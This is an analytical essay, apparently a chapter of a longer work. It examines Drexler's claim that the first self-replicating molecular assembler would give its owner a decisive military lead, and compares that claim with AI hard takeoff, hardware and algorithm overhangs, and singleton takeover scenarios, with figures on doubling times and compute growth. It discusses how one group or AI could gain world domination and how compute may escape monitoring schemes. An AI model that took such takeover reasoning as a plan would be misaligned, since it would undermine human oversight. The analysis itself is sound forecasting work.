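# The assembler breakthrough and the idea of a sudden, decisive lead in AI

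## What an assembler is and what its inventor said it would do to world power

A molecular assembler is a proposed machine, smaller than a bacterium, that would build objects by moving reactive molecules into position under the control of a program. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler described it in the 1980s, and nobody has built one. Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), which made the idea widely known, argues that the first group with a working assembler that could copy itself would very soon be able to defeat any rival, and would probably use that ability to keep rivals from catching up. Writers on artificial intelligence have since made a similar argument, with a self-improving AI in place of the self-copying machine, so whether Drexler's argument was sound matters beyond nanotechnology.

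### Chemistry by position

Chemists mostly do not control where their molecules go. They mix them in a vessel, and heat keeps the molecules tumbling until some collide at the right angle and hard enough to react. This works well for small molecules and for chains, which have only one free end where the next piece can join, but badly for large, lumpy molecules. In chapter 1 of *Engines of Creation*, Drexler imagined a rounded molecule with a hundred hydrogen atoms on its surface and a chemist who wants to replace just one of them. Stirring will seldom work, because little directs the small molecules in the liquid to one particular hydrogen atom.

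Drexler's answer was to pick the atom by its location. His assembler would use a robot arm like those in car factories, but only about a thousandth as long as a human hair is wide. A clamp would hold the object being built. The arm would carry a small reactive molecule at its tip to the spot specified by the program and press it against the object until a bond formed. It would then pull back, leaving a few atoms behind, and fetch the next molecule. The push of the arm would drive the reaction, as heat does in a flask. After enough of these moves, the object would be a gear or a length of diamond fibre, with nearly every atom where the designer wanted it. This is positional chemistry, and specialists call the bond-making step mechanosynthesis.

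Living cells already contain something like an assembler. The ribosome makes proteins by joining amino acids in the order encoded by a strand of RNA. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), a survey of the field, explains that a ribosome extends a chain using a single kind of bond, while an assembler could change tools, make several kinds of bond, and control the position and angle of each new piece in three dimensions. The book also describes an arm that Drexler designed in 1992, which is 100 nanometres long and has about four million atoms and, excluding the base, 49 parts. By Drexler's calculation, the arm might put a fragment on the wrong end of a double bond only once in 10<sup>15</sup> attempts.

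Laboratory work in 2026 is a long way from that. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes placing carbon atoms two at a time on silicon at 4 kelvin, in patterns of up to 18 atoms. Success rates ranged from 84 to 97 percent depending on the step. At 93 percent, the rate for the simplest placement, a run of a hundred placements would be flawless less than once in a thousand tries. Better tools can change such rates a good deal. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) describes a redesigned molecular tool for the opposite job, removing silicon atoms from a surface, which worked in all 163 trials.

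### Why an assembler could build another assembler

An assembler that can put atoms into almost any stable arrangement can probably build copies of itself, since it is such an arrangement too. Drexler drew this conclusion almost in passing in chapter 1, ending his list of what assemblers could build with "including more assemblers".

To copy itself, an arm would also need raw materials and energy, machinery to process the materials, extra arms to hold the work, probably a simple computer, and a set of instructions, according to Chapter 4 of the book. The instructions are stored on a long molecule that works like a punched paper tape. They describe the arm, the tape reader and the rest of the machinery, and the machine also copies the tape so that each copy can repeat the process. Drexler estimated that the whole machine would contain well under a billion atoms and take about a quarter of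 an hour to copy itself. With a different program, the same machines would build other products. In Drexler's best-known illustration, they grow a rocket engine in a vat in less than a day.

This reasoning has a gap, because a machine that can build almost anything might still be unable to make one of its own parts, such as a particular tool tip. Freitas and Merkle point out that the phrase "universal assembler" occurs in *Engines of Creation* only in a section heading, and that Drexler concedes in his notes to the book that assemblers could not build everything that could exist. Ventura (2026) writes in *Engines of Creation at 40* that an assembler need not be universal and a factory need not be able to reproduce itself, just as a semiconductor plant does not make semiconductor plants. Someone would therefore have to engineer self-copying on purpose. Drexler's argument about power requires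 self-copying, though most peaceful uses of an assembler do not.

### From a chemistry paper to a movement

The physicist Richard Feynman suggested in 1959 that machines could build progressively smaller machines, down towards the scale of molecules. Drexler (1981), in *Molecular engineering*, a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, proposed building up from molecules instead, starting with proteins. Chemists could not predict how a natural protein would fold, but Drexler argued that engineers needed only to find some proteins that fold predictably, and that they had an astronomical number of possible sequences to choose from. Designed proteins would make up the first machines, which would build a second generation out of tougher materials.

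Drexler did not mention war in the paper. He did remark, in brackets, that labour costs would approach zero for production equipment as well as for products, which is an early form of the idea of a self-copying machine. Near the end he advised anyone concerned with humanity's long-range future to consider the "opportunities and dangers" of the technology, but he did not elaborate.

By 1985 Drexler was lecturing on replicating assemblers, and in 1986 he published *Engines of Creation*, with a foreword by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. The book is for general readers and covers medicine, spaceflight and artificial intelligence as well as weapons. He made the technical case in *Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of his doctoral thesis at MIT. By then he was calling the field molecular nanotechnology, meaning manufacture by machines that place matter with atomic precision. The word "molecular"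 is worth keeping because most of what is now called nanotechnology is the science of very small particles and thin films, and does not involve assemblers.

The preferred design later changed from swarms of microscopic replicators to a factory about the size of a microwave oven, fed with pure chemicals. According to the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded in 1986 to promote the book's programme, later analysis showed that swarms were far from the most efficient way to manufacture with atomic precision. The swarms also frightened people, and Drexler's own warning about runaway replicators, the "gray goo" problem, put many scientists off the whole subject. The change of design doesn't undermine the argument about power, provided that such factories can make more factories.

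Foresight ran the first nanotechnology research conference in Palo Alto in 1989 and held regular gatherings for its supporters. The Extropians, a loose and largely Californian movement of technological optimists, discussed many of the same topics in their magazine and, from the early 1990s, on a busy e-mail list. People in these circles discussed nanotechnology alongside thinking machines, and the first post on Foresight's blog, in May 2000, even announced a paper on how to build an AI that rewrites its own source code.

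### The leading force in 1986

When Drexler wrote the book, the United States and the Soviet Union had been in a nuclear standoff for four decades. He used the term "leading force" for whichever organization or alliance would develop assemblers first. In chapter 12, he openly argued that the democracies were already the leading force, because together they led the world in software and biotechnology, and that they should stay ahead. If they dropped out, he argued, a more repressive state would take their place. The rival he had in mind was the Soviet bloc.

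Drexler did not expect the new technologies to produce a standoff like the nuclear one. In the past, a country could fall several years behind in technology and still keep a rough military balance, but he thought that with fast replicators or advanced AI, a one-day lag might be fatal. Nuclear weapons can destroy armies and spread terror, but they cannot occupy territory or govern people, and Drexler thought the new technologies could do both. They would also be harder to ban. Reactors are big and bombs need rare isotopes, so inspectors know what to look for, but replicators would be microscopic, and ordinary biochemistry leads towards them in small steps.

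Drexler's central claim, in chapter 11, is that a state could "rapidly create a decisive military force" if it made the assembler breakthrough, meaning that it was the first to have a working assembler that could replicate. Towards the end of the chapter he called this advantage "temporary but overwhelming". He expected the leader, if it doubted that it would win a long arms race, to use its strength to make sure that no opponent caught up. The advantage would be temporary because other groups would eventually develop assemblers too, so the leader would have to act before they did.

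### The argument in six steps

Drexler never set this out as a list. The pieces are scattered through the book, and in order they come to roughly this:

1. Replication is fast. Assemblers copy themselves, and the copies copy themselves, so what counts is the doubling time, the time that a population of machines (or an economy) takes to double. If it is well under an hour, the leader can go from one machine to an industry in days.
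2. The designs are ready. Engineers can design and simulate products before any machine exists that could build them, a practice that Drexler called design-ahead. On the day of the breakthrough the leader already has plans for things to make. People who write about AI use the word overhang for a similar situation, in which a stock of unused capability, such as hardware or data, becomes usable all at once when one missing advance arrives.
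3. Machines take over the engineering. In chapter 5 Drexler expected AI systems built by assemblers to do design work about a million times faster than people. One route was to copy the neural structure of a brain into faster hardware. A working software copy of a particular human mind later got the name upload, or "em" for emulation. When an AI improves the design of AI, and the improved AI does so again, the process is recursive self-improvement.
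4. The leader needs no outside supply. Assemblers would work from common materials and sunlight, without labour. The technical term is closure: the share of its own parts and inputs that a self-replicating system can make for itself. With high closure, one group could outgrow the rest of the world combined without trading with it, and growth of that kind, however long it takes, is a local takeoff.
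5. A short lead becomes supremacy. Lead time is how long the front-runner has a capability before the next group gets it. If the first four steps hold, a lead of days or weeks buys an arsenal that nobody else can resist.
6. The leader uses its supremacy to stop rivals from developing assemblers of their own, or at least from turning them into weapons. The temporary advantage becomes permanent.

Any of these steps could be false even if the others are true, so each has to be tested separately. If each has a four-in-five chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all are true is about one in four. That estimate is somewhat too low, because the second and third steps can partly substitute for each other. A leader with enough designs could manage for a while without automated engineers, and a leader with automated engineers could start with few designs. If either one is enough,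 the same odds give about a two-in-five chance overall. The fourth step has no such substitute, because a machine that needs a part from an outside supplier can multiply only as fast as the supplier delivers.

The steps also rest on different kinds of evidence. The first four are mostly claims about engineering and economics, and physics and chemistry can put limits on some of them. The last two are about what armies can do and what governments would choose to do. Drexler admitted that his claims about politics were less secure, but only at the start of chapter 12, after he had made the claim about decisive force.

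### The same ideas in the vocabulary of AI

Three terms from the later debate about AI are close to parts of this argument. A hard takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level AI to vastly superhuman AI in minutes, days or weeks, too fast for anyone else to respond. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "decisive strategic advantage" to mean a lead in technology and other resources big enough for complete world domination. His *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines a singleton as a world order in which a single decision-making agency at the highest level can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain.

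| | Hard takeoff | Decisive strategic advantage | Singleton |
|---|---|---|---|
| In plain words | AI goes from human level to far beyond it before others can react | One group is strong enough to take over the world | One agency has the final say everywhere and can keep it |
| Counterpart in 1986 | The "great upward leap" in technology (chapter 5) | The leading force's "temporary but overwhelming" advantage (chapter 11) | A leading force that lets no opponent catch up (chapter 11) |

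The match is loosest in the first column. Drexler's leap spans many fields of technology and ends when the laws of nature allow no further improvement. A hard takeoff is a rise in an AI's ability, and it could happen without assemblers. The singleton is also broader than its counterpart, since Bostrom's definition doesn't require conquest or a technological race. LessWrong's *Singleton*, a reference entry on a forum where much of the AI debate took place, gives two examples: an AI after runaway self-improvement, and a world government equipped with mind control and social surveillance.

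## Exponential replication: how one machine becomes an arsenal

Replication comes first in the argument, and most of it is arithmetic. If a machine takes a time *T* to build a copy of itself, and every copy goes on to do the same, then after a time *t* the number of machines is

*N* = 2<sup>*t*/*T*</sup>

Drexler calculated his doubling time, *T*, of a quarter of an hour by dividing the number of atoms in the machine by the number it could place per second. The parts he listed came to fewer than 150 million atoms, which he rounded up to a billion to be conservative. He assumed an arm could place a million atoms per second. Some enzymes process molecules nearly that fast, and an arm fifty million times shorter than a human arm should be able to swing about fifty million times as often. A billion divided by a million gives a thousand seconds, roughly the time a bacterium takes to replicate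 in good conditions.

The original machine working alone would make 36 copies in ten hours. If every copy also builds copies, the number of machines doubles 36 times in that period, reaching 2<sup>36</sup>, or about 68.7 billion. Drexler calculated that the replicators would weigh a ton in less than a day, outweigh the Earth in less than two, and outweigh the Sun and planets combined four hours later, though their supply of chemicals would run out long before that.

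His figures are nearly right. If the atoms weigh about as much as carbon, one machine has a mass of 2 × 10<sup>-17</sup> kilograms, and the population reaches a tonne after 18 hours and the mass of the Earth after 38. The Sun is about 333,000 times as heavy as the Earth, so matching it takes 18 more doublings, or five hours rather than the four he gives. The error doesn't affect his point, because growth at this speed would use up the bottle, or any other supply, almost at once.

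### What a head start is worth

Mark Gubrud (1997), in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, applied the same arithmetic to an arms race. He assumed a replication time of perhaps fifteen minutes. The first machines would multiply for several hours, until they ran short of matter or energy. They would then build more specialised production machinery, which would build the weapons. The whole process might take as little as a day. Gubrud wrote that a country one generation of replicators behind would face roughly a two-to-one disadvantage in forces.

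Neither writer stated how large an advantage a lead of a given length gives, but it follows from the formula. If two groups have the same doubling time *T* and start with the same amount of machinery, but one starts earlier by a time *L*, the leader has 2<sup>*L*/*T*</sup> times as much machinery as the other for as long as both keep growing. With a doubling time of fifteen minutes, a one-hour lead gives the leader 16 times as much machinery, and a three-hour lead about 4,000 times as much.

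Those ratios can't go on rising for long. If replicators double every fifteen minutes, a gram of them becomes a billion tonnes in about 50 doublings, or 12.5 hours. A billion tonnes is about half the world's annual steel output. If the leader has materials for only that much, a week's lead gives it no bigger an arsenal than half a day's lead, though it gives more time to use the arsenal unopposed.

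With a doubling time of one month, the same growth takes a little over four years. A one-month lead then gives a 2-to-1 advantage in numbers, and a one-day lead gives an advantage of about 2 percent. In terms of numbers of weapons, Drexler's warning that a one-day lag might be fatal therefore depends on a doubling time well under a day.

It also depends on the two sides having equally good machines, which Gubrud thought unrealistic. Suppose the follower starts an hour late but its replicators take 12 minutes to double instead of 15. It catches up five hours after the leader began, when both have doubled 20 times, and then stays ahead. Starting with more replicators also helps, since a kilogram is ten doublings ahead of a gram.

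Once materials run out, the effect of a head start depends on who owns them. Suppose each side has enough on its own territory for a billion tonnes. The leader reaches that limit first and stops growing while the follower keeps doubling, so the leader's advantage falls from 16 to 1 to 8 to 1, then 4 to 1, then 2 to 1, and an hour later the two are level. But if both draw on a common pool, such as the seabed or nearby space, the leader has 16 of every 17 tonnes when the pool is empty, and the follower has nowhere to get more. Gubrud thought that most countries had enough natural resources for an arsenal many times larger than any that has ever existed, and he expected rivals to turn to the oceans and space after using up what they had at home. So a head start disappears when each side reaches its limit, unless the leader has already used it, whether to take the shared resources or in some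 other way.

A machine making weapons isn't copying itself. On Drexler's figures, replicators can build their own mass of another product in one replication time, taken here as fifteen minutes. Suppose a leader has 16 tonnes of replicators and a follower has one. If the leader switches entirely to weapons, an hour later it has 64 tonnes of them and still 16 tonnes of replicators. The follower, which kept copying, now has 16 tonnes of replicators as well. After another hour the follower has 256 tonnes, and could outbuild the leader's whole arsenal in fifteen minutes. A leader that arms therefore has to act soon, or else keep part of its machinery copying and arm more slowly.

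### What slows the copying

The fifteen-minute doubling time applies to a mature machine with everything it needs within reach. A gram of replicators in a vat with a thousand tonnes of suitable chemicals would use them up in about 30 doublings, or seven and a half hours. After that, the replicators could multiply only as fast as someone delivered more chemicals. Gubrud expected early systems to be slower, to need vats or some other controlled environment, and to consume more energy and more specialised feedstocks.

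Drexler's later work supports the same conclusion. In *Nanosystems* (1992), he proposed a "minimal" assembler, which Freitas and Merkle describe as floating in a solution of ready-made molecules. Each molecule would carry a "handle" of several dozen atoms for the machine to grip. The discarded handles would usually take up more room than the product, so the machine would need a pump to remove them. Its power and instructions would come from outside, as pressure pulses in the liquid.

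This assembler has only about 20 million atoms, but it performs about 200 operations a second instead of a million, so it would need about a day to build something as complex as itself. At that rate, a gram takes 50 days to become a billion tonnes, and a group with an hour's lead has 3 percent more than its rival. Freitas and Merkle add that Drexler gave no method for separating the new machine from its parent without disturbing the parent's interior. The design was meant to be simple, so a better one could be much faster. Still, this design seems a fairer guide than the 1986 figure to what a group would have on the first day.

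Energy is probably the hardest limit. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* (Binder, 2026) puts the minimum chemical energy needed to make a kilogram of most materials at between a few and a few tens of megajoules. At ten megajoules per kilogram, the last of the 50 doublings, from half a billion tonnes to a billion, takes 5 × 10<sup>18</sup> joules. Delivering that in fifteen minutes would take about 300 times the power the world now uses. A group that wanted to grow this much this fast would have to stockpile an enormous amount of fuel beforehand, which would be hard to hide.

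Solar-powered machines don't need the stockpile, but they can replicate only as fast as they collect energy. Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, calculates this limit from the energy payback time, which is how long a power source takes to produce as much energy as went into building it. If a panel takes 100 megajoules to make and yields 10 a day, its payback time is ten days. Even if every panel's output goes into making more panels, their number cannot double in less than about seven days (the payback time multiplied by 0.69).

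Binder then sketched a solar power system designed only to reproduce quickly, with panels of thin plastic film that last a year. Including the batteries, power lines, factories and transport delays, he estimated that it would double in between about ten days and a month. Nanotechnology would be slowed in the same way wherever it had to store power overnight or send it over long distances. If it could do all its work on the spot, Binder could not rule out a doubling time of several days.

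Some algae double every couple of hours on sunlight, so a doubling time of several days is not a physical minimum. But an arsenal has to generate electricity and hold a large structure together, which algae do not do.

Waste heat is mainly a problem when building large solid objects. Drexler calculated that a sheet of assembler arms, each placing a million atoms a second, would take over a year to build a slab one metre thick. Arms fast enough to do it in a day would give off enough heat per square metre to cook hundreds of steaks. He proposed making small blocks elsewhere, where the heat could escape, and having larger machines stack them.

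Errors slow growth because a broken copy can't replicate. If a fraction *p* of the copies work, the population grows by a factor of 1 + *p* in each cycle instead of 2. The 1992 design could tolerate an error rate as high as one in a hundred million operations. At one operation per atom, about four in five of its copies would then be flawless, and growth would slow only slightly. The billion-atom replicator of 1986, with the same error rate, would average ten errors per copy. If any error were fatal, only one copy in 22,000 would work, and the doubling time would increase from a quarter of an hour to about six months. Real machines could survive some errors. Drexler also expected mature assemblers to make only one error in 10<sup>15</sup> operations, which would spoil only one copy in a million.

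### Copies of software and copies of factories

These problems don't arise with an AI system, since copying it means loading the same file onto another computer. The doubling time is close to zero, so the formula hardly applies. The copies fill the available chips almost immediately, and after that their number grows only as more chips are added or each chip runs more copies.

That growth is fast for an industry but very slow for a replicator. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026). Capacity to run AI agents has grown faster, at a rate equivalent to doubling every five and a half months, according to *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026). *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates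 that two years of chip production could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, with the supply of fast memory as the limiting factor.

There is little idle hardware for a new population of copies to run on. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for AI output seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. A company could, however, move chips from serving customers to running the copies. Something like this may be happening on a small scale at OpenAI, where researchers' use of coding agents has recently doubled about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That growth can continue only until it reaches the limit of the company's chips.

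Weapons also need factories, and their output doubles more slowly still. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that production of robotic arms doubles about every eight years and that of drones in a little under three. Production of humanoid robots doubles every six months, but from a base of only 16,000 in 2025, and most buyers want them for research or publicity. To estimate how much urgency could speed this up, Denain and Rivière looked at American fighter plane production, which went from growing 1.25-fold a year to 2.8-fold in the Second World War, a doubling about every eight months. They concluded that a comparable shock might shorten the doubling time for established kinds of robot to 10–16 months. New factories would take six to nine months to build in China and often more than two years in the West. The world's output of precision gears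 would limit humanoid production to about half a million a year until suppliers expanded.

Denain and Rivière assume that people run the factories, and they leave out robots that build robots. Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) covers the case in which AI can do all the work. He started from the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and added the cost of robots and chips to replace the workers. He calculated that such an economy could double in about a year at the fastest, if it reinvested all its output. Doubling would take 20 months if it reinvested only half, and closer to two years if it gave up fossil fuels.

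Even a tenfold rise in the price of robots and chips would change the result little, because a $30,000 robot that replaces a $30-an-hour worker around the clock pays for itself in six weeks. The limit on growth is the machinery, buildings and power plants that the economy needs anyway. The more detailed *AI Industrial Takeoff, Part 1* (2026) finds that ore depletion hardly matters either, though cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown about fourfold.

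In the comments on that article, one reader objected that advanced chip factories are so complex and slow to build that they might hold back growth, perhaps after a few doublings. Binder replied that chips are a small part of total capital and that an economy can make up for long lead times by expanding the industry early, but he had not yet studied the question in detail. Today's economy also has the wrong mix of industries for this kind of growth, and he expects its total output to take several years to double the first time. But he assumes 2017 production methods, and better technology would speed up growth. With his solar design, the energy supply might allow doublings in weeks, though he suspects that robots and chips would then be harder to produce that quickly.

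All these doubling times can go into the same formula:

| What doubles | Doubling time | Lead needed for 16 to 1 | Value of a one-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mature assemblers (Gubrud) | 15 minutes | 1 hour | Resources run out first |
| Drexler's 1992 assembler (Freitas and Merkle) | 1 day | 4 days | About a billion to 1 |
| Solar power built for fast copying, best case (Binder) | 10 days | 40 days | 8 to 1 |
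| Capacity to run AI agents (Li) | 5.5 months | 22 months | 1.13 to 1 |
| AI chips sold per quarter (Juniewicz and You) | 9 months | 3 years | 1.08 to 1 |
| Fully automated economy (Binder) | 1 year | 4 years | 1.06 to 1 |

In the lower rows, a lead of days or weeks gives almost no advantage in quantity. Binder notes that a two-year head start would mean four times the production, which is a serious advantage, but a rival would have two years to notice. Existing shares of industry can matter as much as who starts first. The United States has received about 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10 percent, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. At a doubling every nine months, that difference equals a lead of slightly more than two years.

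## Designs prepared in advance: why the first machine would release a backlog

Replication would give the leader a great deal of machinery, but without other designs the machinery could only make more of itself. A new missile or aircraft takes years to design, and Drexler's argument allows only days, so the argument depends on design-ahead, which means preparing designs before the machinery to build them exists. At the end of chapter 3 of *Engines of Creation*, Drexler wrote that design-ahead was sure to happen, and that the only questions were when it would start and how far it would go.

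### Designing for a machine that nobody has

Drexler's example was Leonardo da Vinci, who drew workable ball bearings about three centuries before anyone could make the parts accurately enough. Leonardo's flying machines, however, could never have flown. He understood geometry and leverage, which explain most of how a slow machine works, but nobody at the time had a science of aerodynamics. Drexler concluded that people can design a machine long before they can build it if the physics behind it is already understood, and he thought scientists already understood the physics of ordinary matter.

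Atoms also remove a difficulty that Leonardo faced, since they "come prefabricated and perfectly standardized". In chapter 5 Drexler contrasted them with a new alloy. Nobody can calculate how the alloy will behave after being forged and bent ten million times, because that depends on tiny cracks, which depend on details of the processing. A part with every atom in a specified place has no such unknown details. Its designers would need to experiment only where that was quicker or cheaper than calculating, or where basic knowledge was missing.

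Engineers also do not need exact predictions. They can trust a bridge cable if they know that its load is smaller than the force that would break it. Drexler expected designers to leave wide margins for errors in their simulations and to prepare alternative versions, so that many systems would work when first built.

Once the assembler arrives, using a stored design takes very little work. An ordinary factory has to retool for a new product, but the replicators in chapter 4 need only a new instruction tape, which they copy and pass to one another. Years of design work could therefore turn into hardware "with unprecedented suddenness". Chapter 11 lists some likely products, including "programmable germs" and copies of existing weapons made from better materials.

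A later breakthrough would therefore cause a bigger jump. If engineers finish a hundred usable designs a year, a five-year delay in the laboratory adds five hundred to the backlog, and all of them become buildable at once. Design software would keep improving, so the later years would probably add more designs than the earlier ones. A ban on building assemblers that still allowed design work would enlarge the backlog in the same way.

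### Would anyone do the work?

Drexler's own historical examples give some reason to doubt that a backlog would build up. He noted that few engineers thought about space stations before rockets reached orbit, and that few mathematicians studied computation before there were computers. He meant this to explain why so few people had looked into nanotechnology, but it also suggests that people don't usually prepare many designs for a machine they don't have. He argued that competition would force them to once assemblers were close and a well-funded programme was developing them. That seems reasonable if the last stage of development is long and everyone can see it coming. It also means that the stock of designs should be small today, when the best laboratories build patterns of 18 atoms.

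Some critics go further and see no point in designing even the assembler yet, since nobody has the tools to build it. Freitas and Merkle reply that this objection treats technology as if it arrived on a fixed schedule. Their main example is Charles Babbage, who had detailed plans for a programmable mechanical computer by 1834. Telegraph relays were common by the 1850s, and Konrad Zuse's computer of 1941 used about 2,600 relays. They argue that someone could have built a relay computer almost a century earlier, but nobody understood that it was possible. They also expect criticism to improve a published design, because experimenters would point out components they cannot make and the designers would replace them.

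The argument is fairly persuasive about the assembler but less so about the backlog. If early design work makes the breakthrough come sooner, there is less time to accumulate product designs. A stock of designs can also be forgotten. Babbage's plans, for example, had little influence on the people who eventually built computers.

### Do simulated designs work the first time?

Babbage's designs also offer some evidence here, though it is mixed. Historians built his simpler calculating machine, the Difference Engine, in 1991, and it worked. But a committee of the British Association reported in 1878 that the design for his programmable machine was incomplete and that practical problems might prevent it from working.

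The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky pressed this point in 2008, in an online debate with the economist Robin Hanson about whether one group could outpace the rest of the world. He found *Nanosystems* suitably cautious everywhere he could check, except on debugging. In his reading, Drexler assumes that when a component fails, it fails immediately, visibly, and without damaging anything else. Yudkowsky compared this with software, where programmers control every bit in a computer, but it still takes millions of programmers to make the bits do what people want. The difficulty of debugging was his main reason for accepting that nanotechnology might arrive gradually, with no state getting a sudden advantage.

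Much depends on the quality of the simulations. If a weapon involves 1,000 separate design decisions, each with a 99.9 percent chance of being right, the design has a 37 percent chance of working as drawn. Ten independent alternatives then have a 99 percent chance of including at least one that works. If each decision has only a 99 percent chance of being right, a design has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of working, and ten alternatives hardly help. They also don't help if the same mistake in the simulation software affects all ten.

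Drexler recognized the problem of shared mistakes in chapter 11, where he wrote that a dozen spare parts are useless if they all have the same fatal flaw, and proposed independent designs and thorough testing. He argued that people who aren't reliably good designers can still arrive at good designs if they are patient and good at testing and tinkering. But a leader with a few days' advantage doesn't have time to be patient. Assemblers would make prototypes quickly, so the delay would come mostly from finding out what went wrong. A design that needs fifty rounds of correction would be ready in about two days if each round took an hour, but would take about a year if each round took engineers a week. Drexler's timetable therefore requires either very good simulations or machines that do the engineering.

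Yudkowsky also objected that a group with a week's lead in replication would still have to design whatever it meant to fight or govern with, unless somebody had already published fully debugged plans. Drexler's idea of copying existing weapons partly answers this, because armies already know how to use them. But someone would still have to translate the plans for a steel missile into instructions for placing atoms, and test them.

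The backlog would probably also be weighted towards offence. Drexler expected dangerous replicators to be much simpler to design than defences against them, just as a bacterium is simpler than an immune system. So the designs most likely to work on the first day would be crude and destructive, and of limited use to a leader who wants to rule.

Yudkowsky thought that a nanofactory with a library of finished designs might let its owner take over the world, but he disagreed with Drexler about whether the library would exist.

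### Overhang: the same argument about computers

In AI, the equivalent backlog is usually computing power. Yudkowsky argued in the same debate that AI could advance more abruptly than nanotechnology, partly because the world already had hardware that nobody knew how to use to its full potential. The right algorithm would make that potential usable, just as an assembler would make it possible to build stored designs.

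Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes several kinds of overhang. A hardware overhang exists if there are already enough computers to run many copies of human-level software, or to run it very fast, when someone writes it. A content overhang is a store of material, such as the internet, that a system could absorb once it can read well enough. An algorithm overhang, meaning improvements that people have worked out in advance, is the closest to design-ahead, but Bostrom considers it less likely.

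A hardware overhang depends on which piece arrives last. In Yudkowsky's example of uploads, if scientists learn to copy a brain while computers are still slow, the first uploads might run at a hundredth of human speed and give their owners no special advantage. If the computers are ready first and the uploads run ten thousand times faster than people, an hour's lead gives them more than a year of thinking. As with design-ahead, delay makes the jump larger. With computing power doubling every nine months, a missing algorithm discovered four years late would have about forty times as much hardware to run on.

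People have to draw up assembler designs deliberately, for a machine they expect, but they buy chips to serve customers and train today's models. A hardware overhang can therefore grow even if nobody foresees the algorithm that will use it, which makes the AI version more plausible. The chips also already work, whereas stored designs might not, although the new algorithm could have bugs.

In other ways, a stock of hardware is less useful than a stock of designs. Whoever draws up a design owns it and can keep it secret, but the chips are spread over many companies and countries, and nearly all are already in use. An inventor of the missing algorithm who owned few chips would have to buy or steal access to more. If the algorithm leaked, others could run it on their own hardware too.

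### How much comes from better algorithms

One sign of an overhang would be large gains from the same amount of computing. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that the computing needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had fallen by a factor of 44 by 2019. Over the same period, Moore's Law at its original rate would have improved hardware 11-fold.

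For recent language models, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of capability using their scores on 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that a model's capability *C* depends on its training computation *F* as

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

where *b* stands for the quality of the algorithms. To find *k*, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods, which gave an average of 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing the second number by the first and taking the exponential gives a factor of about six, so each year a given capability needed about a sixth as much training computation as the year before.

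The best models improved by 0.55 a year in total on the same scale, so the central estimate implies that slightly more than half of the improvement would have happened with no growth in training runs. This estimate is very uncertain, and the yearly factor could be anywhere from 1 (no progress) to 50, depending on which of Meta's three model families *k* is taken from.

Figures from Anthropic support the same conclusion. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, the company's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. The strongest models may have used more, since the figure covers only most of the releases. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish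 thinks much of the recent gain came from better algorithms.

These gains show that there was an overhang. If a method from 2026 gets the same result with a sixth of the computing, then the computers of 2025 could have produced a better model than they did. But each gain also uses up some of the overhang, because it brings the hardware closer to the best it can do. Nobody knows how good the best possible algorithms are, so nobody knows how much overhang is left. The estimates of yearly progress don't show it running out, but they cover different tasks and can't be combined into one trend.

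For the assembler analogy, the pace of release matters more than the amount. Drexler's backlog comes out all at once because a single machine unlocks it. Algorithmic progress so far seems to have come from a long series of smaller advances. The biggest recent one was probably the reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. Ho and colleagues found that progress roughly doubled in speed from about April 2024, some months before the first such models came out, and a forecast made in September 2024 would have been only slightly too low a year later. That is far less abrupt than releasing years of stored progress in a week, though it doesn't rule out a larger advance that nobody has found yet.

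Some of the measured progress also depended on having more hardware, because many algorithms help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a company's new methods save a factor of about 3 in compute at this year's scale, but only 2.5 at last year's. If the hardware stays fixed, the smaller figure applies. Davidson thinks the correction is small, because companies probably measure progress every few months, and their training runs don't grow much in that time.

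Finding the algorithms takes hardware too, because researchers must test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models software progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times computing power to the power 0.45. By that formula, ten times the labour on the same chips speeds up progress only about 3.5 times. Assembler designers would be better off in this respect if they could trust their simulations without experiments.

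An overhang that is used up slowly can still matter a great deal, because it changes who can build a dangerous system. If the number of operations needed falls sixfold a year, a capability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would take 10<sup>25</sup> in about 15 months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a lower rate, threefold a year, and still concludes that inspectors would have to monitor more and more hardware to catch a given capability. In *backslashN's Shortform* (LessWrong, 2026), backslashN took Kaplan's disclosure to mean that the computing power outside any monitoring scheme might already be enough, or might be soon.

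## Whether the breakthrough would come on a single day

A head start matters only if it begins at a definite moment. In Drexler's scenario, it begins on the day one group first has a self-copying assembler and nobody else does. If machines instead gradually gain the ability to copy themselves, in several countries at once, the doubling formula still holds, but no group has the growth to itself.

### The pile in the squash court

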